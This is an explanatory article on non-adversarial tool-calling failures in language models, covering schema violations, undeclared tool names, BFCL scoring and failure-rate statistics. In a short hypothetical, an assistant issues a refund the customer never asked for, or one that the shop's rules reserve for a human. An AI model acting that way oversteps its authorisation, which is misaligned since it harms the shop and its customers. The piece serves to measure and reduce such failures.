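# How Often Tool-Calling Models Break Their Declared Schemas Without an Attacker

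## What a tool call is and how it can break its declaration

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a large language model get other software to act on its behalf. With each request, a developer sends the model a list of functions, such as one that looks up the weather or one that refunds a customer. When the request needs one of them, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names the function and fills in its inputs. A separate program, not the model, reads that text and runs the function. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used library for open models, says that the model requests a call and the developer is responsible for handling it. Red Hat, an enterprise software company, describes tool calling as the whole mechanism by which AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, turn reasoning into action.

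The tool declaration is the list of functions. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally describes the inputs, or arguments, that the function takes. The tool call is the structured text the model produces, and the harness is the program around the model that sends the declaration and executes the calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the developer specifies the operations and the shape of their inputs, and the model determines when and how to call them. Models sometimes break this contract even when no attacker is involved. They call undeclared functions, leave out arguments, invent new ones, or put the wrong number into an otherwise correct call.

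### A declaration and a correct call

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that can issue refunds. Its harness sends this declaration with every request:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer for one item. Amount in euros.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
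      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "late", "missing"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Everything under `parameters` is the schema, written in JSON Schema. JSON is a plain-text data format in which an object is a set of named fields between braces, and a JSON Schema is JSON that describes other JSON. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the body that standardises internet protocols, defines a schema as a list of rules that place any JSON document either inside or outside a set. A refund call with one bad field therefore fails, even if every other field is correct.

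In the refund schema, `properties` lists the fields and their types, `enum` limits the reason to three values, `required` names the fields that must appear, and `additionalProperties: false` forbids any others. JSON Schema's *object* explains that a listed field is optional unless `required` names it, and that extra fields are allowed unless the schema forbids them. Without the `required` and `additionalProperties` lines, an empty object (`{}`) would be a valid refund request. Developers do leave such lines out. For example, the sample non-strict declaration in OpenAI's *Function calling* doesn't forbid extra fields. Any count of schema violations therefore depends partly on how much the schema's author chose to forbid.

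Now a customer writes that a mug in order A-1042 arrived cracked, and asks for the €18.50 it cost. The correct call is:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 18.50, "reason": "damaged"}}
```

### From request to execution

The harness puts the customer's message, the shop's own instructions and the declaration into one request. A language model has no separate channel for a list of functions. It only continues a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special symbols. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that this is true of chat models too. The serving software, which runs the model and converts its input and output, therefore turns the whole request into a single text. It follows a chat template, a fixed pattern for that family of models that marks where each message begins and ends.

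Qwen's *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, shows the full template for Qwen3. The template places each function's schema between a pair of tags in the system message, the opening message that carries the developer's instructions. It then adds an instruction in plain English to write each call as a JSON object with a name and arguments, between another pair of tags. The model therefore receives the refund tool only as text in its prompt. OpenAI's hosted models work in much the same way. The company inserts the functions into the system message in a syntax it has trained the model on, and bills the developer for the extra tokens. The worked example in Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* uses its own notation, with a special token in place of quotation marks.

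The model then generates its answer token by token. Training on many examples makes it likely that the refund call will have the right shape, but nothing at this stage guarantees it. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) writes in *Better Models* that an unconstrained model "is merely following a learned convention". Qwen's *Function Calling* warns developers that its models' output may depart from the protocol even with a proper template, and that production code needs countermeasures. The convention is also stronger for some tools than for custom ones like a shop's refund tool. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common operations, such as editing files, and trains its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with those exact signatures. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

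Instead of relying on convention, providers can use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would violate the schema as the model writes. They offer it as a strict mode, and whether it is on depends on settings that a developer may never have looked at. OpenAI's Responses interface tries to convert each schema to strict form and falls back to what the company calls best-effort calling when it cannot. Its Chat Completions interface stays non-strict unless the developer requests strict mode. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, vLLM, an open-source program for running models, applies the constraint when the developer forces a particular function or requires some call. If the model is free to call a tool or not, vLLM constrains the arguments only when at least one tool opts in and the parser supports it.

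The model's output is still text, and a parser in the serving software has to find the call in it. Red Hat shows three formats: JSON between tags, bare JSON with different field names, and a special token followed by something like a line of Python. The parser must be configured in advance for the model's format, and a mismatch can lose or alter a call that the model wrote correctly. Google's sample parser for Gemma 4, for instance, converts anything that looks like a number into a number, even if it is quoted, so an order ID made only of digits would fail a schema that requires a string.

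Before running anything, the harness should check that the name is in the declaration and that the arguments satisfy the schema, but in practice this step is optional. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Don't trust the output for functions*, points to a comment in the company's Node.js library warning that the model may produce invalid JSON or make up parameters, and telling developers to validate first. Yet the sample code in Qwen's guide runs the function on the arguments without checking them against the schema.

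Finally, the harness executes the refund, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then answers the customer or writes another call, and the cycle repeats until it writes no more calls. If validation failed, the harness adds an error message instead of a result, and the model usually tries again.

### How the refund call can fail

The request about the cracked mug can go wrong in all of these ways:

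| Class | What the model writes | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared call | `{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 18.50, "reason": "damaged"}}` | Name lookup in the harness |
| Malformed call | `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount":` | Parser |
| Schema mismatch: missing field | `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 18.50}}` | Schema validator |
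| Schema mismatch: wrong type | `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": "18.50", "reason": "damaged"}}` | Schema validator |
| Schema mismatch: invented field | `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 18.50, "reason": "damaged", "notify": true}}` | Schema validator |
| Out-of-scope call | The correct call, after the customer has only asked how refunds work | Rules in code, or a reader of the conversation |
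| Valid but wrong call | `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 1850, "reason": "damaged"}}` | Comparison with the order record |

A call to an undeclared tool needs a separate check, because the schema covers only the arguments, not the tool's name. Harnesses handle these calls differently. One of OpenAI's code samples stops with an "unknown function" error. Google's demonstration for Gemma 4 searches every function in the running program for a match. According to a comment in the code, this can be dangerous in production, and a fixed dictionary of allowed tools is safer. With Google's approach, a call to `refund_order` would run if the shop's program contained an internal function of that name, even if the tool was never declared.

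Malformed calls tend to cause visible errors because the parser or the JSON reader fails. But Red Hat points out that a parser may miss a call that isn't in the format it expects, so the agent loses a step and no error appears in the logs.

The most familiar schema mismatch is a wrong type. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs an integer number of passengers and receives the string "two" or "2". Another mismatch is an invented field, which Ronacher encountered with Claude Opus 4.8 in Pi, a harness whose edit tool takes pairs of old and new text. The model supplied the pairs but added keys of its own, including `requireUnique`, `matchCase` and `in_file`. In the invalid calls he inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, but Pi still rejected the calls. A harness that discarded unknown keys would have made the edit, so a schema mismatch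 does not always mean that the model got the task wrong.

The out-of-scope call in the table is identical, character for character, to the correct one. It is a failure because the customer in that conversation didn't ask for a refund. The same call would also be a failure if the customer had asked for the money but the shop's instructions reserved refunds above €15 for a human. Checking the call's form can't detect either failure. A spending limit is easy to write into code, but a person or another model has to read the conversation to tell whether the customer asked for a refund.

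A valid but wrong call differs in that a call was needed, but with different values. Here the model has written the price in cents. The schema accepts 1850 because it is a number, and the customer could receive a hundred times the price of a mug. JSON Schema's maintainers acknowledge that a schema cannot contain arbitrary code, so it cannot express certain relationships between pieces of data. They expect a validator for complex data to need a second, semantic check in a general-purpose programming language. For the refund, this check would compare the amount with the order record. It would not help if the model had given the reason as "late", because only the customer's message contradicts that.

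A wrong value is often a reasonable guess. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, a user asks for the temperature in Paris, and the model fills in France and Celsius without being told either. If the user meant Paris, Texas, the same call would pass every structural check but return the temperature in the wrong city. Constrained decoding doesn't prevent such errors. According to vLLM's documentation, enforcing a schema on a named function guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

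### Ordinary failures and outside causes

A failure is non-adversarial when nobody has tried to cause it. No web page, email or tool result that the model reads contains instructions planted to steer it, and the user is not trying to provoke a bad call. The user may still be unclear or mistaken. A customer who mistypes an order number, asks in good faith for a refund that the rules forbid, or explains the problem over forty rambling messages is not an attacker, but one who falsely claims that a manager has approved €500 in order to get it is. An honest mistake and a lie can look the same in a log, which makes non-adversarial failures harder to measure in live systems. This problem hardly arises in a benchmark whose designers wrote the customer's side themselves.

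A count of the model's mistakes should also exclude faults in the tools. If the refund service is down, or the harness times out waiting for it, the model didn't cause the failure. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* distinguishes a tool execution error, such as a weather service returning a server error, from an invalid call, such as one with no location. But the harness can report both to the model with the same error flag, so a count of flagged results would mix outages with the model's mistakes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classifies agent failures more finely, separating actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning, incorrect invocations of a tool, and runtime errors during execution.

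Even then, a failure can suggest the wrong cause. Suppose the model swaps two digits and requests a refund on order A-1024, which does not exist. The shop's database returns an error that looks like a fault in the tool, though the model supplied the wrong value. A malformed call can also look like the model's mistake when the harness's length limit cut the response off partway through the call. Anthropic's interface marks such responses with a distinct stop reason, so a harness that checks it can tell truncated calls from those the model got wrong.

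## How failure rates are counted

Most published figures on tool calling come from one benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In the paper of the same name, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write that no standard test existed before it because it is hard to judge whether a call is valid and hard to collect a varied set of real functions. BFCL reports accuracy, the share of test items that a model gets right. Subtracting that figure from 100% does not give a schema failure rate, because the remainder also includes many failures unrelated to schemas.

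### How BFCL scores a call

A basic BFCL item has a user's request, one or more function declarations and a reference answer. UK Government BEIS's *BFCL*, which documents a partial port of the benchmark, gives an example with the function `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k` and the probability of success `p`. The reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

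BFCL parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the structure that a compiler builds from a line of code, because a character-by-character comparison would fail a model that wrote the same arguments in a different order. The function name is at the root of the tree, and each argument has its own branch with a value at the end. The checker then compares the tree with the declaration and the reference answer. The function name must match, every required argument must be present, and no undeclared argument may appear. Each value must have the right type and be one of the values that the reference answer accepts. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method tolerates reordered arguments and differences in formatting but is strict about types. A call with `p="0.6"` would therefore fail, because the value is a string and the item declares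 `p` as a `float`. BFCL follows its own conventions for types, and `float` is not a JSON Schema type.

For some items, including this one, the checker instead runs the model's call and compares the result with the expected one. This method can accept calls that the tree comparison would reject. For example, `n=20, k=15, p=0.4` describes 15 failures instead of 5 successes and gives the same probability, apart from any rounding.

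In multi-turn items, the user makes several requests in one conversation and the model's calls change a simulated system, such as a set of files. Different sequences of calls can reach the same result, so BFCL compares the system's state at the end of each turn with the expected state. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) points out that if the reference answer has calls for a turn and the checker can't decode any from the model's output, the turn fails immediately, whatever text the model wrote.

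### Versions and scores

The first version of BFCL had single-turn items written by experts, which the leaderboard calls "non-live". The second added "live" items, with functions and prompts contributed by hobbyists and companies, according to Salesforce's announcement of an audio version of the benchmark. V3 followed in September 2024 with multi-turn tasks. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 4,951 items in V3, 1,000 of them multi-turn. The Gorilla project, which runs the leaderboard, announced V4 in July 2025. V4 added web search, tasks that require the model to store and retrieve memories, and a test of sensitivity to prompt format.

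Single calls count for little in V4's overall score. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark with an open evaluation library, lists the weights as 40% for web search and memory together, 30% for multi-turn tasks, and 10% each for live calls, non-live calls and items where the model should call nothing. In the guide's sample run, which used ten items per subset, Alibaba's qwen-plus scored 85% on both live and non-live calls but 52% overall, because it scored only 37.5% on multi-turn tasks and 36% on web search and memory.

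The newest available leaderboard figures are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded. Bhavsar's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning* ranks it first, with 77.47% overall. It scored about 89% on non-live calls, 68.38% on multi-turn tasks and 73.76% on memory. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports V4 results for Granite 4.1 3B, an IBM model small enough to run on a laptop. Granite scored 87.04% on non-live calls, 76.54% on live calls, 23.00% on multi-turn tasks and 33.55% on memory. It is about two points behind Opus on non-live calls and 45 points behind on multi-turn tasks.

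For single-turn calls there is a finer breakdown. Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, report these V3 accuracies, in percent, for models using their native tool-calling formats:

| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live, simple | 72.6 | 72.9 | 66.4 | 75.3 |
| Non-live, multiple | 95.5 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 96.5 |
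| Non-live, parallel | 94.5 | 89.0 | 69.0 | 92.0 |
| Non-live, parallel multiple | 92.0 | 77.5 | 40.0 | 90.5 |
| Live, simple | 89.5 | 71.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 |
| Live, multiple | 78.9 | 70.4 | 62.2 | 79.9 |
| Live, parallel | 87.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Live, parallel multiple | 83.3 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 83.3 |

"Simple" items offer one function and need one call. "Multiple" items offer several functions to choose from, "parallel" items need several calls at once, and "parallel multiple" items combine the two.

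All four models do worse on simple non-live items than on those where they also have to choose a function, probably because the simple score averages Python, Java and JavaScript items. In EvalScope's sample run, qwen-plus got all ten Python items right but only five of the Java and six of the JavaScript items, for an average of 70%. Some of the live scores also rest on very few items. EvalScope counts only 16 live parallel items, so the gap between 87.5% and 68.8% is three items. *PROOF-Gen* found that rerunning the same model changed scores on 60-item categories by up to 3.3 points, or two items, because of randomness in the serving software.

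### Why accuracy does not give a schema failure rate

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40% on parallel multiple items doesn't mean that 60% of its calls broke their schemas. It may have made too few calls, or perfectly valid ones with values that the reference answer didn't accept. BFCL has an error analysis script that sorts failed items, and *Live API-Bench* (2025) describes its labels in the order in which the script applies them:

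| Label | What went wrong | Class of failure |
|---|---|---|
| `instruction_alignment_failure` | No readable JSON, or instructions about the output ignored | Malformed call |
| `wrong_func_count` | Too many or too few calls | Missing or out-of-scope call |
| `wrong_func_format` | JSON without the expected name and arguments | Malformed call |
| `hallucinated_func_name` | Function not in the declaration | Undeclared call |
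| `wrong_func_name` | Wrong choice among declared functions | Out-of-scope call |
| `missing_required_parameter` | Required argument left out | Schema mismatch |
| `unexpected_param` | Extra argument | Schema mismatch |
| `value_error` | Wrong type or wrong value | Schema mismatch, or valid but wrong call |

Even this breakdown doesn't give an exact schema failure rate. The last label combines wrong types, which a schema validator would catch, with wrong values, which it usually wouldn't. The script also stops at the first problem it finds, so if a model calls an invented function and leaves out an argument, only the invented name is counted.

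Other tests suggest that schema failures can be a small part of all tool-calling failures. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) tested Bulgarian models on 120 cases. The smallest untuned model, BgGPT-2.6B, failed to make an expected call in 60 of them, but no model produced malformed JSON. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates tool-use scenarios from tool specifications, sorted 360 records with faulty arguments by their worst fault. The worst fault was a wrong value in 223 records and a wrong type, missing argument or wrong argument name in 58 (16%). Those last three are the faults that a schema validator most clearly catches.

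In multi-turn tasks, the schema failure rate can be higher than 1 minus accuracy. A model may send a malformed refund call, read the error message and send a correct one. The item passes because the final state is right, although a schema failure occurred. When an item fails, the label may not identify the cause. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 multi-turn tasks, of which MiniMax-M2.7 passed 25 and failed 25. BFCL labelled 20 of the failures as a mismatch in the system's state and the other five as empty responses. A mismatch could come from a skipped action, a wrong value or a rejected call that the model never repaired.

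Some of these verdicts are wrong. Experts who read the full records of 200 BFCL V4 tasks disagreed with the benchmark on 40 of them. BFCL had failed some runs because of punctuation or details irrelevant to the task, and others because it stopped the run before the model could correct itself.

Settings can also lower the score without any mistake by the model. Berkeley's evaluation package counts any category that the user didn't run as zero in the summary scores. Web search can score zero because nobody supplied a key for the search service. *Close the Loop* (2025) used V3 instead of V4 after technical problems left every new V4 item at zero. EvalScope has a setting that converts dots in function names to underscores during evaluation, for models that don't use dots. Without it, a correct call could look like a call to an unknown function.

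Measuring a schema failure rate requires a validator that checks each tool call against its declared schema. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, runs such a validator on live traffic.

### What to divide by

The same failures can give very different rates, depending on the denominator. Suppose the online shop's refund assistant has handled five conversations, and a validator has checked every call. The log is invented, with far more failures than a real shop would tolerate:

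| Conversation | Customer's request | Model responses | Tool calls | Bad calls | Responses with a bad call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund a mug | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Done |
| 1 | Refund a plate too | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Done after a retry |
| 2 | Refund five items | 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Done after retries |
| 3 | Where is my order? | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Done |
| 3 | What are your opening hours? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Done |
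| 4 | Refund two late orders | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Done |
| 5 | Refund a lamp | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Never refunded |

A response is one output of the model, which can contain several calls or only text. In conversation 2, for instance, the model wrote five calls in its first response, three of them bad, then repeated those three correctly and finally told the customer. An episode is a whole conversation. The log gives six rates:

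| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad calls per call | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Responses with a bad call, of all responses | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Responses with a bad call, of those with any call | 4 of 13 | 31% |
| Customer requests with at least one bad call | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Episodes with at least one bad call | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Episodes that ended in failure | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Text-only responses lower the per-response rate without making the model more reliable. Retries affect the per-call rate because each one is another call. If the harness had never retried, the log would contain 5 bad calls out of 15, or 33%, and three failed episodes instead of one. Companies that sell access to models usually use "request" to mean one exchange with the model, so their per-request rate corresponds to the per-response rate here.

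Published studies differ in the same way. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) counts a BFCL entry as correct only if every required call is present and has the right arguments. If an entry needs three calls and each independently has a 92% chance of being right, the model will pass only 78% of such entries. GPT-5.2's 77.5% on parallel multiple items could therefore reflect a much higher success rate per call. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts errors returned by tools, which made up 24,510 of 177,700 tool returns (13.8%) across nine benchmarks. This isn't the model's failure rate, because a tool can return an error even when the call was correct.

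### From one call to many

A low rate per call can still mean frequent trouble in a long task. If each call fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the calls are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate per call | Number of calls | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
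| 0.1% | 200 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 39% |
| 8% | 10 | 57% |

Bhavsar warns that an agent that picks the right function 90% of the time can still fail nine tasks in ten. By this formula, the failure rate reaches that level when a task requires 22 calls and any mistake makes it fail. For his other example, a sequence of 12 steps, the formula gives a failure rate of 72%.

The formula assumes that every call has the same chance of failing and that one failure doesn't affect the next, but real failures tend to cluster. *Agent Seer* found most of them on three of seven tool servers, with Git the worst, and almost none on the other four. If 5% of conversations involve a tool on which 10% of calls fail, and calls in the other 95% never fail, the average is still 0.5% per call. But when each conversation has 100 calls, only about 5% of conversations have a failure, instead of the 39% the formula predicts,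 and those have ten on average. For a given average rate, differences between conversations always lower the share that has any failure. A developer whose users mostly work with Git can still expect more failures than the average rate suggests.

The failure rate can also rise as a task goes on, which a rate measured on short tasks would not show. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes coding agents that get worse at an accelerating pace in long conversations and repeat calls that have already failed. If the rate is 0.1% for the first 100 calls and 0.3% for the next 100, the chance of at least one failure in all 200 calls is 33%, compared with 18% at a constant 0.1%.

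Successful retries lower the failure rate. If a model fails on 8% of calls, the harness detects every failure, and one retry fixes 90% of them, 0.8% of calls remain bad. The chance of at least one unrepaired failure in ten calls then drops from 57% to about 8%. But if half of the original failures are valid but wrong calls that no check detects, 4.4% of calls remain bad and the chance is still 36%.

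### When no failures are observed

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent...*, found no undeclared calls among 2,599 calls by Claude models. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^2599. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^2599 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2599) ≈ 0.00115

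When the test finds no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.115%, or 1,150 failures per million calls. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure. Dividing 3 by the number of calls gives approximately the same bound. Some studies use a two-sided interval, which would put the upper limit at 0.14% for the same data.

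The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a developer who needs a guarantee has to plan for the bound. At 0.115% per call, a task of 200 calls has a 21% chance of at least one undeclared call. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 calls without a failure, and the same task would then have at most a 2% chance of an undeclared call.

Clustering also weakens this guarantee. Suppose the 2,599 calls came from 260 conversations of about ten calls each, and the calls in each conversation either all fail or all succeed. The test would contain only 260 independent observations, and the bound would be 1.15%, ten times higher. Akash and Gupta also pooled five versions of Claude. If each made a fifth of the calls, the bound for any one version would be about 0.57%.

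## Calls to tools that were not declared

Undeclared calls should be the easiest failure to count, because the only check is whether the tool's name appears in the current request's declaration. In ordinary benchmarks they make up between 0% and about 4% of a model's calls. Some published figures are far higher, usually because they include other mistakes, such as picking the wrong declared tool or calling the right one too early.

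### Where the names come from

Unless the serving software limits a model to the declared tool names, the model can write any name that seems likely in context, including the name of a tool that doesn't exist.

Sometimes a model calls an undeclared tool whose name closely resembles a declared one. In *CostBench*, a travel-planning benchmark, Qian, Su and colleagues (2025) describe a model that called `Attraction_Finish` when the declared tool was `Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps`. Qwen3-14B kept the long ending but changed a word, calling `Attraction_Finalize_from_Step1_3Steps`. The benchmark generates tool names from templates, so many of them differ by only a word or a number. A model that has picked up the pattern can easily produce a name that fits it but was not declared.

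Other names come from training. In *Hallucinated tool request throws GroqException if in message history*, a post on the forum of the model-hosting company Groq, a developer describes giving Llama 3.1 8B a single tool, `get_weather`. When that tool failed, the model called `brave_search`, a search tool that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to use but the developer had never declared. Models also try to call `get_weather` when it has not been declared. A reply in *Agent keeps thinking about calling non-existing get_weather tool*, a thread on the forum of the agent library LangChain, attributes this to the many tutorials that use the name. *Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a call to an undeclared `search` tool that came with a usable final answer. These are single incidents, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

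In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend skills (add-ons that an agent can download from a public registry) from memory alone. Without any defence, 40.8% of the recommendations were for skills that didn't exist, and the same invented names recurred across prompts and models. Grounding the agents in retrieved information cut the rate to 3.2%. A tool-calling model always has the declaration in its prompt, which is probably why it invents names so much less often.

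The third source of these calls is the conversation history. Dograh's *The in context learning problem in multi node agents* describes voice agents that work in stages, each with its own tools. If the harness passes the full history to the next stage, the model sees earlier calls to tools it no longer has and may call those tools again. In Dograh's agents, such a call returned nothing and the conversation continued, so no error reached the logs. Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, has also called tools from its history.

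The harness therefore has to check each name against the current list, not an earlier one. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) tests this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The test script registers an arithmetic tool, uses it, removes it and then calls it again from a saved definition. The system refuses that call and carries out the script's other 12 operations. No model chose any of these calls, so the test shows only that the check works.

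BFCL deliberately includes a similar situation. *Critical-State RL* (2026) describes one category of multi-turn tasks in which the benchmark withholds the tool needed for the user's request, and the harness announces it in the next turn. Until then, the model should wait or only look things up.

Removing a tool doesn't usually make a model invent one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested 15 requests with the requested tool removed from the list. Qwen 3 4B named a different listed tool in 10 of them, Gemma 3 4B in 12 and Llama 3.1 8B in 13, so at most five requests per model could have led to an invented name. A missing tool can lead to an out-of-scope call, which a name check won't catch.

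### Claude and Qwen3 on BFCL

The most direct measurement is Akash and Gupta's Tool-Existence Hallucination Rate, the share of calls made to undeclared tools, which they measured on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Five Claude 4.x models, released over eleven months, made 2,599 calls, none of them to an undeclared tool. Across six sizes of Qwen3, the rate rose from 0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.87% at 14 billion, then fell back to 0% at 32 billion.

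The type of distractor, or decoy name, that the model called most often also changed with model size. At 1.7B it was a name spelled much like the real one, such as `issue_refunds` for `issue_refund`. At 4B and 8B it was a random name matched to the real one, and at 14B it was a synonym, such as `reimburse_customer`. This could mean that larger models confuse tools with similar meanings rather than similar spellings. But the pooled Qwen3 results contain only 14 undeclared calls, so the most common type at a given size may be based on two or three calls.

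The curve over model size has the same weakness. In one condition the 8B model made 253 calls. If the 14B model made about as many, its 1.87% amounts to five undeclared calls, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 4.3%. A model with no undeclared calls in 250 could still have a true rate of 1.2%. If the 14B and 32B models were equally prone to the error and made equal numbers of calls, all five errors would fall on the 14B model one time in 32. With six sizes to compare, such a peak could easily appear by chance. Akash and Gupta call the problem "a mid-scale Qwen3 phenomenon", but 14 events are too few to establish that.

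A model that called the same declared tool for every request would score 0%, so the 0% at 0.6B also doesn't mean that the smallest model is good with tools.

The evidence for a difference between Claude and Qwen3 is much stronger. If both had the same error rate and all calls were independent, the chance of all 14 errors falling among Qwen3's 973 calls rather than Claude's 2,599 would be less than one in ten million. The reason for the difference is less clear. Akash and Gupta ran Qwen3 with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which saves memory but can change a model's output and may degrade some model sizes more than others. The full-precision models could have lower error rates and a different pattern across sizes.

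### The "tool not found" reply

Akash and Gupta also tested a remedy that needs no training. The harness looks up each proposed tool name in its registry. If the name is missing, the harness sends the model one structured `tool_not_found` error instead of running the call, and lets it try again. Undeclared calls fell from 14 in 973 to 0 in 945. The model may still write a bad name the first time, because the error only helps it correct the call afterward.

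If the reply had no effect, each of the 14 errors would have been about equally likely to occur with or without it. The chance that all 14 would occur without it is about 1 in 14,000, the p-value that Akash and Gupta report. But this calculation treats the errors as independent. If they came from only four conversations, in each of which the model kept repeating one bad name, the chance would be closer to 1 in 15. Zero errors in 945 is also compatible with a remaining error rate of up to 0.32%.

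A second version of the reply left out the list of available tools. Qwen3-8B again made no undeclared calls, this time in 253 calls, and Akash and Gupta conclude that the structure of the error matters and the list doesn't. The comparison is too small to show that, because the model's rate was already below 1.87% and 253 calls with no undeclared ones can't rule out a rate of 1.2%. The shorter reply still has advantages, because it uses fewer tokens and doesn't reveal the names of internal tools. *IACM-RL* (2026), which trains models for a mobile assistant, uses the longer form and lists every available tool after the error.

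The remedy had nothing to fix in Claude's calls, and Claude's pass rate under strict scoring fell slightly. Akash and Gupta therefore recommend the remedy only for models that need it. But the drop may be noise, since they had just 60 tasks, and *PROOF-Gen* reports shifts of up to two items when the same model was rerun on BFCL categories of that size. If Claude never called an undeclared name, the harness never sent the error message, so the message can hardly have caused the drop.

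### Counts from larger tool lists

*MCP-Bench* (2025) gives per-call figures for 20 models on 104 tasks. Its 250 tools come from 28 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Each task also comes with ten irrelevant servers, which add more than 100 tools to the list. The benchmark reports the share of calls that name an available tool separately from the share that run successfully. Subtracting each from 100% gives these rates for a selection of the models:

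| Model | Undeclared calls | All calls that failed to run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| o3 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| Nova Micro | 4.0% | 12.2% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Undeclared names account for a minority of the failed calls for most of them, and for at most 1.1 of the 7.2 points for GPT-4o. The rest are errors in running a tool that exists, caused by bad arguments, a missing resource or a fault in the tool.

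Larger models do not always make fewer calls to undeclared tools. Llama 3.1 70B makes about a fifth as many as Llama 3.1 8B, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b makes nearly twice as many as gpt-oss-20b. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of 2.3%, a task of 20 independent calls has a 37% chance of including at least one call to an undeclared tool.

*CostBench* needs more untangling. Its invalid-call rate covers wrong names, wrong parameters and calls to declared tools whose inputs the model hasn't obtained yet. Qian and colleagues also count the premature calls separately, but they put wrong names and malformed parameters together under "Wrong Parameters". That count is therefore an upper limit on undeclared calls. Dividing it by the total number of calls, estimated from the average number of valid calls per task over 381 tasks, gives the last column:

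| Model | Invalid calls, as reported | Declared tool called too early | Wrong name or parameters | Upper limit on undeclared calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.50% | 347 | 19 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21.26% | 314 | 6 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.96% | 318 | 1 | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.04% | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.73% | 0 | 19 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91% | 11 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72% | 6 | 0 | 0% |

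GPT-4o's 20% figure includes at most one call with an undeclared name, out of roughly 1,600 calls in total. Nearly all its invalid calls were to declared tools in the wrong order, which a name check would not catch.

The Qwen3 rows also fit poorly with a peak at 14B, because the 32B model has 19 errors that could involve tool names and the 14B model has one. Some or all of the 19 may be parameter errors, and the two benchmarks use very different tools. Still, these rows don't support choosing the 32B model to avoid undeclared calls.

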